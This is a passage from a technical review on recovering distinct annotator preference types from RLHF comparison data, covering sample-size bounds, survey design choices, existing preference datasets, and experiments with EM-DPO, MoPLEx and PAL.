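The guarantee requires K to be much smaller than n^(2/7), which is only 3.7 for 100 responses. It also restricts the types' answer profiles. A type's profile lists, for each pair of responses, the chance of choosing one minus the chance of choosing the other. The profiles must be sufficiently different and linearly independent. This rules out types with exactly opposite preferences, because one profile is the negative of the other. Linked comparisons can identify opposite types, so this limit comes from the algorithm, not the data.

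For two types, the number of people the guarantee requires is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons each person makes, so the total number of comparisons stays the same. This trade-off is much better than the one for a single question because the theorem assumes that the types are clearly different and follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer still needs at least three comparisons from each person, because the algorithm uses three answers from the same person together.

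A developer might instead want to sort individual people into types. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, do this by calculating each response's wins minus its losses for each person. With 100 responses there are 4,950 possible pairs, and two people may have judged no pair in common. Their lists of net wins are easier to compare because each has only 100 entries. The algorithm groups people with similar lists, then fits one Bradley-Terry model to each group. The fit still works if a few people are in the wrong group.

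For N people, Wu and colleagues prove that about

K · max(n, N) · log n · (log N)²

comparisons per type are enough to estimate the scores of almost everyone accurately. When n and N are similar, each person has to make only about K² comparisons, times logarithmic factors. The dependence on N is unavoidable here, because nobody can be sorted without making at least one comparison.

The theorem's assumptions are favourable, though. All types are equally common, and every response gets an independent random score from each type, so the types' tastes are unrelated. Real types that agree about accuracy and disagree only about tone would have much more similar lists of net wins. The constants are also large. For two types, 1,000 people and 1,000 responses, meeting the theorem's condition would require each person to compare about two-thirds of all 499,500 pairs. The formula is therefore much more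 useful for seeing how the requirement grows than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

For best-of-three choices, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give upper and lower bounds for the correlated probit. To estimate every mean and covariance to within ε, their algorithm needs a number of three-response rankings that grows as n²/ε², times logarithmic factors and γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. The algorithm chooses which triples to show and doesn't have to show every possible triple out of the n responses, a number that grows as n³.

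The lower bound also grows as n²/ε², because every pair of responses has to appear together often enough to reveal how their utilities vary together. For 100 responses, with utilities scaled so that their average variance is one, estimating every covariance to within 0.0125 with 95 percent confidence takes about half a million choices. The factor γ^(−24) appears only in the upper bound. If the rarest ranking becomes half as common, the guarantee requires about 17 million times as much data. The true requirement may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

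### Sample-size rules from choice surveys

Researchers who run stated-choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical options such as jobs or medical treatments, have much simpler rules. Rose and Bliemer (2013), in *Sample size requirements for stated choice experiments*, write that researchers have had to use rules of thumb or collect samples of arbitrary size. A popular rule by Johnson and Orme says that

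N ≥ 500c/(t·a),

where c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t is the number of choices each person makes and a is the number of options per choice. *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch*, a study of women's preferences in India and Nigeria, applied it with three levels, ten choices and two options, which gives a minimum of 75 women per group. The study also reports Orme's advice to at least double the minimum.

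The rule is equivalent to requiring that N·t·a/c be at least 500, so each level of the attribute should appear about 500 times in the whole survey. Under this rule, people and comparisons per person are interchangeable. A survey comparing short and long answers needs 500 comparisons, whether from 500 people who make one each or 250 people who make two each. But in the evenly divided population, only the repeated comparisons from the 250 people would reveal the division.

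A more careful approach starts from the coefficient that the researcher wants to detect. *Preferences in adolescents and young people’s sexual and reproductive health services*, a Nigerian study, uses a formula by de Bekker-Grob and colleagues:

N > [(z_(1−β) + z_(1−α)) · √Σ / δ]².

Here δ is the expected size of the coefficient, Σ is its variance in a sample of one person, and the z terms are the normal quantiles for power 1 − β and significance level α. The expected values come from a pilot study. The largest sample the formula required was more than the Nigerian researchers' resources allowed, so they settled for 859 people.

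The variance depends on which options people see, so a good design can reduce the required sample size. Rose and Bliemer propose a measure called S-efficiency, which uses prior guesses of the coefficients to find the design that needs the fewest people. They developed it for multinomial logit models, which give everyone the same coefficients.

A researcher could apply the same variance formula to a latent class model. If the guessed types were nearly opposite and the comparisons were anonymous, the formula would give an enormous variance, which would be a correct warning. But the researcher has to guess the number of types and their weights first, and a guess based on a pilot study with anonymous comparisons might be badly wrong. *Medical Brain Drain*, a survey of 527 medical students who made 16 choices each, notes that mixed logit and analyses of differences between people have no universally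 accepted power formula. It used Johnson and Orme's rule as a benchmark for its main model.

### Data requirements by format

In the table, n is the number of responses and ε is the error the developer will accept. The growth rates omit constants, which can be very large.

| Data | What the data identify | How the requirement grows |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparisons, two equal groups with weights β and −(1 − g)β | Both types, unless g = 0 | At least about 80/g² comparisons for small g, just to see that people aren't guessing |
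| t answers per person to one question, any population | How choice probabilities vary across people, to limited accuracy | Worst-case error above 1/(4t), however many people answer |
| 2K − 1 answers per person to one question, K types | The types' choice probabilities and shares | People exponential in K in the worst case, and about 2^(4K − 2) times as many when the gaps between types halve |
| About K² log K answers per person to one question, K types about 1/K apart | The types' choice probabilities and shares | About K³ people |
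| Three or more linked comparisons per person, K clearly different types | Each type's scores and share | K^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴ people |
| Linked comparisons from N people in K equal types with unrelated tastes | The type and scores of almost every person | K² max(n, N) log n (log N)² comparisons in total |
| Rankings of three responses, normally distributed utilities | Average utilities and their covariances, but no list of types | n²/ε² rankings, times logarithmic factors and a factor that rises steeply when some rankings are rare |

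## Which comparisons should be collected, and do existing RLHF datasets qualify?

The cheapest way to make preference types easier to identify is to record who made each comparison. A random code that stays with an annotator from one session to the next is enough, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. Other choices about data collection remove further ambiguities:

| Design choice | What it helps an analyst tell apart |
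|---|---|
| A persistent pseudonymous ID for each annotator | Opposing camps from people who are guessing |
| A block of questions that everyone answers | Differences between people from differences between prompts |
| Some repeated questions, preferably days apart | Lasting preferences from noise and from habits that last one session |
| Some best-of-three choices or rankings | Opposing camps from guessing, even without IDs |
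| A "no preference" button | Having no preference from having one that keeps changing |
| Response pairs that vary each feature separately | A taste for short answers from a taste for, say, plain ones |
| Random order of responses, recorded with the time | Preferences from position habits and fatigue |

IDs create a privacy risk because people's conversations can reveal who they are. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) released the feedback of 1,500 people under pseudonymous IDs in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They checked the text for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but acknowledge that some risk remains. Questions from a shared block are safer because the annotator doesn't write anything.

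Each repeated question also needs answers from many people. To estimate τ, the measure of lasting disagreement, an analyst subtracts the square of the average preference μ. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, the simplest estimate from n forced choices is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average. For an evenly split question with ten answers, this bias is 0.1, about a sixth of the true value of 0.64 in the evenly divided population. A correction removes the bias but not the sampling error.

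### Responses that differ in the right ways

None of these measures helps if the responses don't differ in the ways people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, comparisons between them can't be used to tell these two groups apart.

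To find out how common this problem is, they gave everyday prompts to 21 language models and classified the answers on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security ("survival") to valuing self-expression. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time, and at least one favoured survival values 30 percent of the time. When they instead asked the model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, which they call negatively correlated sampling, the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

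The change also affected what a model could learn in a second experiment, where an AI judge simulated an annotator who always prefers one of the four values. Fine-tuning on the judge's choices between independently written responses barely changed the model's behaviour, even when 21 different models had written the responses. With negatively correlated responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same judge made the choices and graded the results, so its preferences stayed the same and only the responses differed.

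But diverse responses may not vary each feature separately. If the traditional response also tends to be the longest, an analyst can't tell which feature people like. A developer could instead request four versions of an answer: short and warm, short and plain, long and warm, and long and plain. Holding a feature fixed also avoids the confusion, but then the data can't show who cares about it. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told their models to write at most 50 words so that length wouldn't influence ratings. The dataset is therefore better suited to finding types that differ in values than in preferred length.

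### Who sees which prompt

Most of the identification results require people's tastes to be independent of the prompts and responses they see. Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers and ask only about code, while the other half prefer long answers and ask only about history. Short answers then win, say, 90 percent of the comparisons about code and 10 percent of those about history. A population with a single type, in which everyone wants short answers about code and long ones about history, would produce the same data. Annotator IDs and repeated questions don't help, because no annotator answers questions about both subjects.

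Randomly assigning prompts makes it possible to tell the two populations apart. The divided population would split evenly on both subjects, and each person's choices about code would predict their choices about history. The single-type population would still choose short answers 90 percent of the time for code and 10 percent of the time for history.

Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, and their choice of topic varied with their identity. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. When Kirk and colleagues used identity to predict topics, 11 percent of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. They warn that this confounds comparisons of which models different groups prefer. But topics don't explain all the disagreement. People still preferred different responses within groups of near-identical prompts, such as the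 versions of "Does God exist?" asked by seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

Self-written prompts are useful because they resemble normal use and the person judging the answer knows what they wanted. One compromise is to collect prompts from some annotators and assign them at random to others.

Follow-up questions create a similar problem when they depend on earlier answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a worker saw two responses at each turn, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. In PRISM, the model that a person rated highest in the first turn wrote both responses in every later turn.

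To see what can go wrong, suppose the evenly divided population first compares a short answer with a long one. Those who pick the short answer then compare another short answer with a medium one, and those who pick the long answer compare another long answer with a medium one. Each camp picks its own favourite length over medium 75 percent of the time, and the other camp's favourite over medium 25 percent of the time. Nine in ten of those who picked short belong to the short camp, so short beats medium 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 percent of the time. Long beats medium equally often, by the same calculation. A population with one type, which likes short and long answers equally and dislikes medium ones, would give the same results, even if the analyst linked each person's two answers.

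The solution is to choose some people's second question at random. Among people who first picked the long answer, 30 percent would prefer short to medium in the divided population, compared with 70 percent in the single-type population.

Adaptive questions are otherwise compatible with a valid analysis, provided that they depend only on recorded answers and the analyst uses the whole record. For a person of type k, the probability of the record is a product of terms of the form

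P(question | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer | question, type k).

The first factor is the same for every type, so it doesn't affect how well each type explains the record. But when people write their own follow-up prompts, that factor can depend on their type, and ignoring it can bias the results.

### Connected comparisons within each type

Even with a single type, we can compare the rewards of two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them, as with the poems and programs earlier. If we draw each response as a point and join any two that someone has compared, the graph must be connected for all the rewards to be comparable. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, by Han, Luo and Xu (2026), describes a stricter condition that Ford proved in 1957. Finite best-fitting rewards exist only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, some response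 in each group has beaten a response in the other.

With several types, each type's own comparisons must form a connected graph. Suppose people who prefer formal answers see only formal ones, people who prefer casual answers see only casual ones, and a third type sees both. The combined graph is connected, but we can't learn how strongly the first two types prefer one style to the other.

Han and colleagues measure the strength of these connections by treating every comparison as a one-ohm resistor. With n responses, the error in the estimated reward difference between responses i and j is at most a constant times

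√(R_ij log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

where R_ij is the electrical resistance between the two points and λ₂, the spectral gap, measures how well connected the whole graph is. Suppose only 100 comparisons join the formal answers to the casual ones. The resistance between the two groups can't fall below 1/100, however many comparisons people make within each group. A type with 10 percent of the population would make only about ten of those 100 comparisons, which raises its minimum resistance to 1/10. The standard error of its reward difference between the styles would be at least 0.63, compared with 0.2 for a population with a single type, even if we knew exactly who belonged to it.

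In RLHF, annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own graph. If rewards are linear in features, prompts can share information, and each type's comparisons only need to vary every feature separately. Random assignment makes this likely for all types at once if annotators of the smallest type together make enough comparisons.

### Choosing questions efficiently

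Some comparisons are worth more than others. For a single reward with weights β, Liu, Shi and Sun give the contribution of one comparison to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights:

σ(β·Δ)[1 − σ(β·Δ)] ΔΔᵀ.

A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the total information matrix. With one feature, the best comparison is one where people pick the better response about 92 percent of the time. If the responses are more alike, the feature has little effect on the choice, and if they differ more, the answer is too predictable to be informative.

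This calculation can fail badly when there are several types. In the evenly divided population, the average weight on length is zero, so a single-reward design would treat every choice as random and use the available pairs that differ most in length. But if the comparisons are anonymous, no pair gives any information about how strong the two groups' preferences are.

Sándor and Wedel (2002) constructed efficient choice-survey designs for mixed logit, which allows for differences in taste, and Bliemer and Rose (2010) extended them to surveys in which each person answers several questions. The extension matters for opposite camps because the information lies in how each person's answers are correlated. If everyone in the evenly divided population answers one question twice, the best question is one where each camp chooses its preferred option about 94 percent of the time. The two answers then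 provide about 85 percent as much information about preference strength as two well-chosen answers would if we already knew everyone's camp.

These designs also need a prior guess at the weights, which should come from a pilot study with linked answers.

Adaptive methods update their estimates as answers arrive. One rule that Liu, Shi and Sun describe picks the comparison whose outcome is hardest to predict. If the model has a single reward, this rule can keep returning to a pair that splits the population evenly, because the outcome never becomes more predictable. Another rule picks the comparison whose reward difference is most uncertain, so it would soon stop picking that pair. If each person's answers are linked and the model includes types, the developer can instead pick the comparison that best reveals a person's type. If someone is equally likely to belong to either of two types, a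 comparison in which 90 percent of one type and 10 percent of the other choose the first option provides 0.53 bits of information about that person's type, while one that both types answer with the same probabilities provides none.

Some adaptive methods also choose whom to ask, and favour annotators whose answers closely follow the shared reward. This is sensible if people differ only in how carefully they read, but if they differ in taste, sincere disagreement looks like unreliability, and the method may gradually stop asking annotators with minority tastes.

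### One budget, three plans

Suppose a developer has a budget for 30,000 comparisons, and a best-of-three choice costs as much as two comparisons. In the true population, 90 percent of people prefer short answers and 10 percent prefer long ones, both with the usual reward difference of 2.2. The developer wants to rule out an alternative in which 80 percent prefer short answers and 20 percent don't care. Both populations would choose each answer equally often in every anonymous comparison, but only the first contains people who would be harmed by a default of short answers.

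| Plan | Measurement | 10% prefer long | 20% don't care | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 anonymous comparisons | Picks short over long | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 15,000 anonymous best-of-three choices | Picks short over two long answers | 74.2% | 72.1% | About 6 |
| 1,000 people answer four questions about length | Picks long all four times | 6.6% | 1.3% | About 7 |

The third plan gives the clearest result and uses only 4,000 of the 30,000 comparisons. The developer could give each of the 1,000 people a longer session with the rest:

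| Part of the session | Cost per person, in comparisons |
|---|---|
| 12 shared questions, four each on length, tone and caution | 12 |
| Four of the same questions, at least a week later | 4 |
| Three best-of-three choices | 6 |
| Eight questions drawn at random from a pool of 80, with a "no preference" button | 8 |

The shared questions show which preferences go together, and the repeats test whether those preferences last. The best-of-three choices check the Bradley-Terry model, and the questions from the pool test whether a person's type predicts their choices on new prompts. If the developer assigns people to the minority when they pick the long answer on at least three of the four length questions, that group will include about 95 of the 100 people who prefer long answers and, by mistake, about three of the other 900.

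This plan also has drawbacks. It covers fewer than 100 questions, while 30,000 anonymous comparisons could cover 30,000 different prompts, which would be much better for training a general reward model. A sample of 1,000 people gives the minority's size only to within about two percentage points, and people who return a week later may differ from those who don't. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* suggests a sensible compromise, which is to keep anonymous comparisons as the default and collect the repeats in a smaller calibration subset. A company that collects 300,000 comparisons could devote a tenth of them to a plan like this. If privacy rules prevent it from linking answers, the anonymous best-of-three choices are a reasonable alternative, as long as the Plackett-Luce model holds.

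### What existing datasets contain

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT data, which come from an early and influential use of RLHF. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset after their experiments, and in February 2026 they described it as the largest open-source multilingual preference dataset. The last row of the table describes a separate survey they ran in the same five countries.

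| Dataset | Annotators | Answers per annotator | IDs | People per prompt | Options | Planned repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Roughly 800 rankings on average | Kept by OpenAI | More than one on some prompts | 4 to 9, ranked | None reported |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | About 1,500 on average, very uneven | Not released | 1 | 2 | None reported |
| Chatbot Arena | Open to the public | Up to the visitor | Varies by release | 1 | 2, plus "tie" and "both are bad" | None reported |
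| PRISM | 1,500 | Median 19 | Yes | 1 | Up to 4, rated | None reported |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median 67 | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 4, pick the best | None reported |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 | 20 | Answers linked | About 5,000 | 4, pick the best | None reported |

The lack of repeated questions makes the disagreement that these projects report hard to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. We can't tell how much of the other 27.4 percent reflects lasting differences between labelers without knowing how often a labeler gives a different answer when asked the same question again. Repeating a few hundred questions could have shown this.

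OpenAI also screened the InstructGPT labelers, partly for agreement with researchers' own rankings, which could have excluded people with unusual preferences. However, a second group that wasn't screened agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3 percent of the time, so there is little sign that the screening created the agreement. The small number of labelers is a more basic limit. Even with random recruitment, a type that makes up 5 percent of the population would be missing from a group of 40 about 13 percent of the time.

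HH-RLHF drew on more people (115), but at one stage about 20 workers had produced some 80 percent of the data. If worker IDs were public, an analyst would have enough data to study those workers individually, but could learn little about how common their preferences are. Even without IDs, an analyst may be able to link some comparisons, because one worker makes all the choices in a conversation, about four on average, and the later transcripts contain the earlier turns. Those choices have the problem described above, since the worker's earlier choices and messages determine the later comparisons. Bai and colleagues also let workers mark how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the weakest preferences, which removed much of the evidence about who had no real preference.

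Chatbot Arena is the largest of these datasets. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over 3 million. The website chooses which models answer, but visitors write the prompts, so they partly determine what they compare. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the website changes how often it draws each model as new ones arrive, while the voting public changes too. An analyst who pools several years of votes could therefore mistake a change in visitors for a difference between models, or the reverse, and should compare votes from the same period. The "tie" button partly substitutes for an abstain option, but a tie could mean either that a visitor doesn't care or that each answer is better in a different way.

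### Choices that become pairs

Several of these projects collected more than pairwise comparisons but trained on pairs. Ouyang and colleagues turned each ranking into between 6 and 36 pairs. They kept each prompt's pairs together in training because shuffling them made the model overfit, but they still fit a single reward to all the pairs. PRISM's ratings retain more information than rankings, since an analyst can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. Even so, Liu, Shi and Sun's example from PRISM reduces the ratings to a preferred answer and a rejected one.

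Splitting best-of-four choices, like those in Community Alignment, into pairs can make a population appear to have an average preference that it doesn't have. Suppose the evenly divided population chooses among one short answer and three long ones, and the short answer gets 39 percent of the choices. If a developer turns each choice into three pairs, with the winner beating each of the other answers, the short answer wins 66 percent of the pairs between short and long. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs would show a preference for short answers. With three short answers and one long one, it would show a preference for long answers. Keeping the original four-way choice, together with the annotator's ID, avoids this error.

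### The datasets that come closest

Among the datasets meant for training, Community Alignment comes closest to qualifying. It has annotator IDs, many answers per person, four options per comparison, some shared prompts, and responses written to differ. Annotators wrote some of the first prompts and all of the later ones, so the first turns on assigned prompts are the safest part to use.

If ten people answer each of the 2,582 shared prompts in those first turns, each annotator answers only about seven of them. With random assignment, two prompts would share only about 0.03 annotators on average, so an analyst couldn't measure how answers to one prompt correlate with answers to another. The analyst would have to combine prompts by assuming that the same features matter in the same way across them. In the budget above, by contrast, all 1,000 people answer every shared question.

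The five-country survey is better suited to finding types than any of the training datasets. Each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60, each with three responses the researchers selected to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, plus a default response from a Llama model. About 1,600 participants should have seen both prompts in any given pair, which is enough to measure joint answers well.

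Zhang, Milli and colleagues averaged each person's choices into a score on each of the two value dimensions. People varied widely within every country, but the scores formed a single peak near the balanced position. At least for these values, this fits a continuum of preferences better than a few sharply distinct types. Types that are closer together could still exist, because each score averages only a handful of choices and the noise could merge two groups into one peak. Comparing how often people give each combination of answers would be a stronger test.

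## How well have estimation methods recovered types in experiments?

Nobody knows annotators' true preference types, so no existing dataset records them, and researchers usually test estimation methods on simulated people. These tests can show whether a method recovers the types built into the simulation. Tests on real people can show whether a method predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. But a method can predict well with the wrong types, so showing that the groups are real takes further evidence, such as finding the same groups in new data.

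### The EM algorithm

Most methods for fitting types use expectation-maximization (EM), a general algorithm for data with a missing label, which here is each person's type. The analyst chooses the number of types K, then starts with K reward models and a guess at their population shares p_1, …, p_K. EM repeats two steps. The first calculates the probability that each person i belongs to each type k:

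γ_ik = p_k P_k(i's answers) / [p_1 P_1(i's answers) + … + p_K P_K(i's answers)].

P_k(i's answers) is the product of the probabilities that model k gives to each of the person's answers. The second step sets p_k to the average of γ_ik over everyone and refits model k to all the data, weighting person i's answers by γ_ik. If there are two types, someone with an 80 percent chance of being type 1 counts four times as much towards model 1 as towards model 2. In EM-DPO, the version by Chidambaram and colleagues, each type has its own language model, which is refitted using DPO with these weights.

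Suppose everyone in the evenly divided population answers the same short-or-long question three times. We start by guessing that there are two equally common types, with type 1 picking short 60 percent of the time and type 2 picking it 40 percent of the time. Under that guess, someone who picks short three times has a 77 percent chance of being type 1. After one round of estimation, the estimate of how often type 1 picks short rises from 60 to 71 percent. The next three rounds raise it to 84, 89 and then the correct 90 percent.

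Now suppose each person answers only once. If we start by guessing that the two types pick short 60 and 40 percent of the time, someone who picks short has a 60 percent chance of being type 1, someone who picks long has a 40 percent chance, and the refitted types again pick short 60 and 40 percent of the time. If we start at 90 and 10 percent, the estimates stay there too. Any starting guess that matches the 50/50 total fits the data perfectly, so EM leaves it unchanged. A guess that doesn't match, such as 70 and 40 percent, moves to about 66 and 35 percent in one round and then stops. EM returns two types in every case, but which two depends on the starting guess.

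Starting values matter even when the types are identified. If two types start with identical models and equal shares, everyone is equally likely to belong to each, so both models receive the same update and never separate. EM-DPO starts with K copies of one fine-tuned model, so Chidambaram and colleagues use K-means, a simple clustering algorithm, to make the initial assignments. They warn that EM can still settle on a poor solution, so it is sensible to run it from many starting points. If several runs fit equally well but give different types, the data probably don't identify the types.

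### EM-DPO with simulated personalities

The first test of EM-DPO uses a dataset of 990 phrases, each scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. Chidambaram and colleagues simulate three types of people. The first type likes phrases that express openness, extraversion and low neuroticism, and the second has exactly the opposite preferences. The third likes phrases that express conscientiousness and agreeableness. The types make up 30, 30 and 40 percent of the simulated people, and each person makes one choice, from either two or three phrases.

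The table shows how often the fitted models predicted each type's choices. When a method produced several models, the score comes from the one that suited that type best.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| K-means then DPO, three phrases | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
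| K-means then DPO, two phrases | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate DPO models with true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Ternary choices helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts. For the third type, binary choices did slightly better than ternary ones, and a single model for everyone did best among the methods without labels. This also fits the theory, because the two opposite types cancel out exactly in anonymous pairs, leaving only the third type's preference in the totals. A single model can learn that preference without accounting for the other types.

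The improvement from ternary choices is modest. For the opposite types, EM-DPO's gain over guessing was only about a third of the gain achieved with true labels. The scores are also noisy. If each score uses the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the best of four models that had learned nothing could score about 53 percent. The binary scores for the opposite types are close to that level. The ternary scores are higher, but repeated runs would provide much stronger evidence.

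The experiment shows that EM-DPO partly recovered the planted preferences, as measured by prediction. It doesn't show that EM-DPO recovered the population. Chidambaram and colleagues don't compare the estimated shares with the true ones, and their tuning procedure chose four types when there were three.

### EM-DPO with simulated survey respondents

The second test uses national opinion polls to simulate 1,500 training users, with 15 percent from Britain, 20 percent from Indonesia, 30 percent from Mexico and 35 percent from Pakistan. Each user answers 32 questions, and each answer is sampled from their country's poll results. A simulated Mexican user, for example, has an 84 percent chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. The rejected response is chosen at random from the question's other options.

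| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
| K-means then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| Separate DPO models with true labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

Knowing everyone's country improves the average by only one point over a single model, so this test can't distinguish the methods well. A better measure would be the percentage of users that EM-DPO assigned to the right country, which Chidambaram and colleagues could calculate because they created the users.

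They put more weight on the reward margin, the average gap between the fitted rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. EM-DPO's margins were larger than those of the models trained with true labels, and they suggest that EM-DPO found further structure within the countries. But simulated people from the same country all draw their answers from the same poll results, so there are no lasting differences between them. The larger margins more likely come from more confident models, or from choosing the model with the largest margin for each country.

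### MoPLEx and longer rankings

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies EM to mixtures of Plackett-Luce models. Zhao, Piech and Xia showed that some mixtures of K types can't be identified from rankings of 2K − 1 or fewer responses. To get around this limit, the algorithm generates extra responses with the base language model and places them, unranked, below the responses the annotator ranked.

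Scoring the extra responses with every type's model is expensive, so MoPLEx scores a few "anchor" responses exactly and estimates the rest with a linear approximation:

r(x,y) ≈ r(x,y₀) + ∇r(x,y₀)·[h(x,y) − h(x,y₀)].

Here y₀ is an anchor, h(x,y) is the numerical encoding of the text that enters the model, and ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to that encoding. The approximation had an average squared relative error of about 5 percent or less in tests on models with up to 34 billion parameters, and it cut computing time and memory by up to a factor of three.

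The main experiments use two datasets. UltraFeedback contains rankings of four responses to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness, and each criterion serves as a type. Persona contains pairwise comparisons for 12 synthetic demographic profiles. The algorithm assigns a type to each ranking rather than to each person, so it does not use information about which answers came from the same person. Clustering accuracy is the percentage of rankings assigned to the right type, and ranking accuracy is the percentage of pairs put in the right order.

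| Method | UltraFeedback clustering | UltraFeedback ranking | Persona clustering | Persona ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 59.3% | 18.3% | 49.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF (mixture) | 27.2% | 60.6% | 18.4% | 49.8% |
| MiCRo (mixture) | 26.6% | 57.7% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| LiPO (single model) | – | 63.3% | – | 57.1% |
| DPO (single model) | – | 58.2% | – | 57.7% |

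The main gains reported for MoPLEx are 43.7 percent in clustering and 15.2 percent in ranking. Both figures match differences in percentage points. The clustering figure is the gap between MoPLEx and the best other mixture on UltraFeedback. The ranking figure is the average gap between MoPLEx and the best single model on the two datasets, although the paper calls it a relative improvement over the mixture methods.

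These are large gains, but they don't show that generated responses solve the identification problem. If two populations give the same rankings of the original responses, their rankings will still match after the algorithm adds the same extra responses at the bottom. The annotators never saw those responses, so their placement is an assumption and adds no information about anyone's tastes. Li and colleagues prove that rankings of the enlarged set identify the types under certain conditions, but their proof uses how often each generated response comes first, and none ever does in the augmented data.

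Some of their other results suggest different reasons for the improvement. On UltraFeedback, removing the generated responses lowered ranking accuracy from 75.0 to 70.7 percent, and splitting the rankings into pairs lowered it to 71.6 percent. Both versions still did much better than the other mixture methods, so most of the advantage must come from something else in the training. Replacing the mixture with a single model lowered accuracy to 65.5 percent, which is better evidence that separate models for the criteria help.

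On Persona, MoPLEx placed 57 percent of comparisons in the correct profile out of 12. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so if the prompts and responses gave no clue to the profile, no method could correctly place more than 2/12, or 17 percent, of comparisons on average across the profiles. The text therefore probably reveals much about the profile. MoPLEx may be detecting which profile a text was written for, which is different from inferring a person's preferences from their choices.

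A separate synthetic test varied the length of the rankings. Each response was a list of two, three or four integers, and each type ranked responses by a different position in the list. With three or four types, pairwise data gave clustering accuracy close to guessing even with 100,000 comparisons, while longer rankings recovered the types. But longer rankings would improve clustering accuracy even if we knew every type's reward function. If the types' scores are unrelated, a pair agrees with a wrong type half the time, while a ranking of four agrees with a wrong type only once in 24. With three types, accuracy from pairs could therefore reach only 58 percent even if we knew all three reward functions.

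The algorithm fell well short of that, so it also failed to learn the reward functions. EM may have failed even though the data were sufficient to learn them. The rewards are linear in the integers and no two types are opposites, which is close to the setting where Li, Zhang and Bing proved that anonymous pairs identify any finite number of types. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply here because it requires continuous features.

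### Correlated tastes in real data

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the correlated probit on real people's rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films. They constructed pairwise and best-of-three choices from these rankings and ratings, then fitted some models to the pairwise choices and others to the best-of-three choices. As in their simulations, each model used a person's ranking of four items to predict a choice between two others.

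Across 16 combinations of dataset and features, the probit trained on best-of-three choices beat the one trained on pairs every time, by one to five percentage points. However, it barely beat a plain logit, which ignores the four-item ranking and makes the same prediction for everyone. The two had the same median accuracy, to the nearest point, in 14 of the 16 cases, and the probit was two points better in one and one point worse in the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that average popularity matters a lot in these datasets, which leaves little for correlations to add.

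The correlations look sensible. People who liked *Spider-Man* more than average also tended to like its sequel, and people who liked *Memento* tended not to like *Pearl Harbor*. The correlations can also matter for decisions even when they don't improve predictions. The best two-item sushi menu according to the logit had two kinds of tuna, while the best according to the best-of-three probit paired tuna with sea urchin, which divides people sharply. The probit's menu included the favourite of more people in the test set. These experiments give evidence of related tastes in real populations, but they can't show whether those populations contain groups, because the model has no types.

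### Giving each user a position

Many personalized reward models don't assign people to types at all. They give each user a position in a space that all users share, and the position determines the user's reward function. PAL, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, introduced, resembles low-rank reward modeling and makes each user a mixture of K prototypes. In one version, the user's reward is a weighted average of K prototype rewards:

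r_i(x,y) = w_i1 r_1(x,y) + … + w_iK r_K(x,y).

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and they are all PAL has to learn about a new user. For a linear version of PAL that uses distances to an ideal point, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed per user grows roughly with K rather than with the number of features, if enough other users have contributed data.

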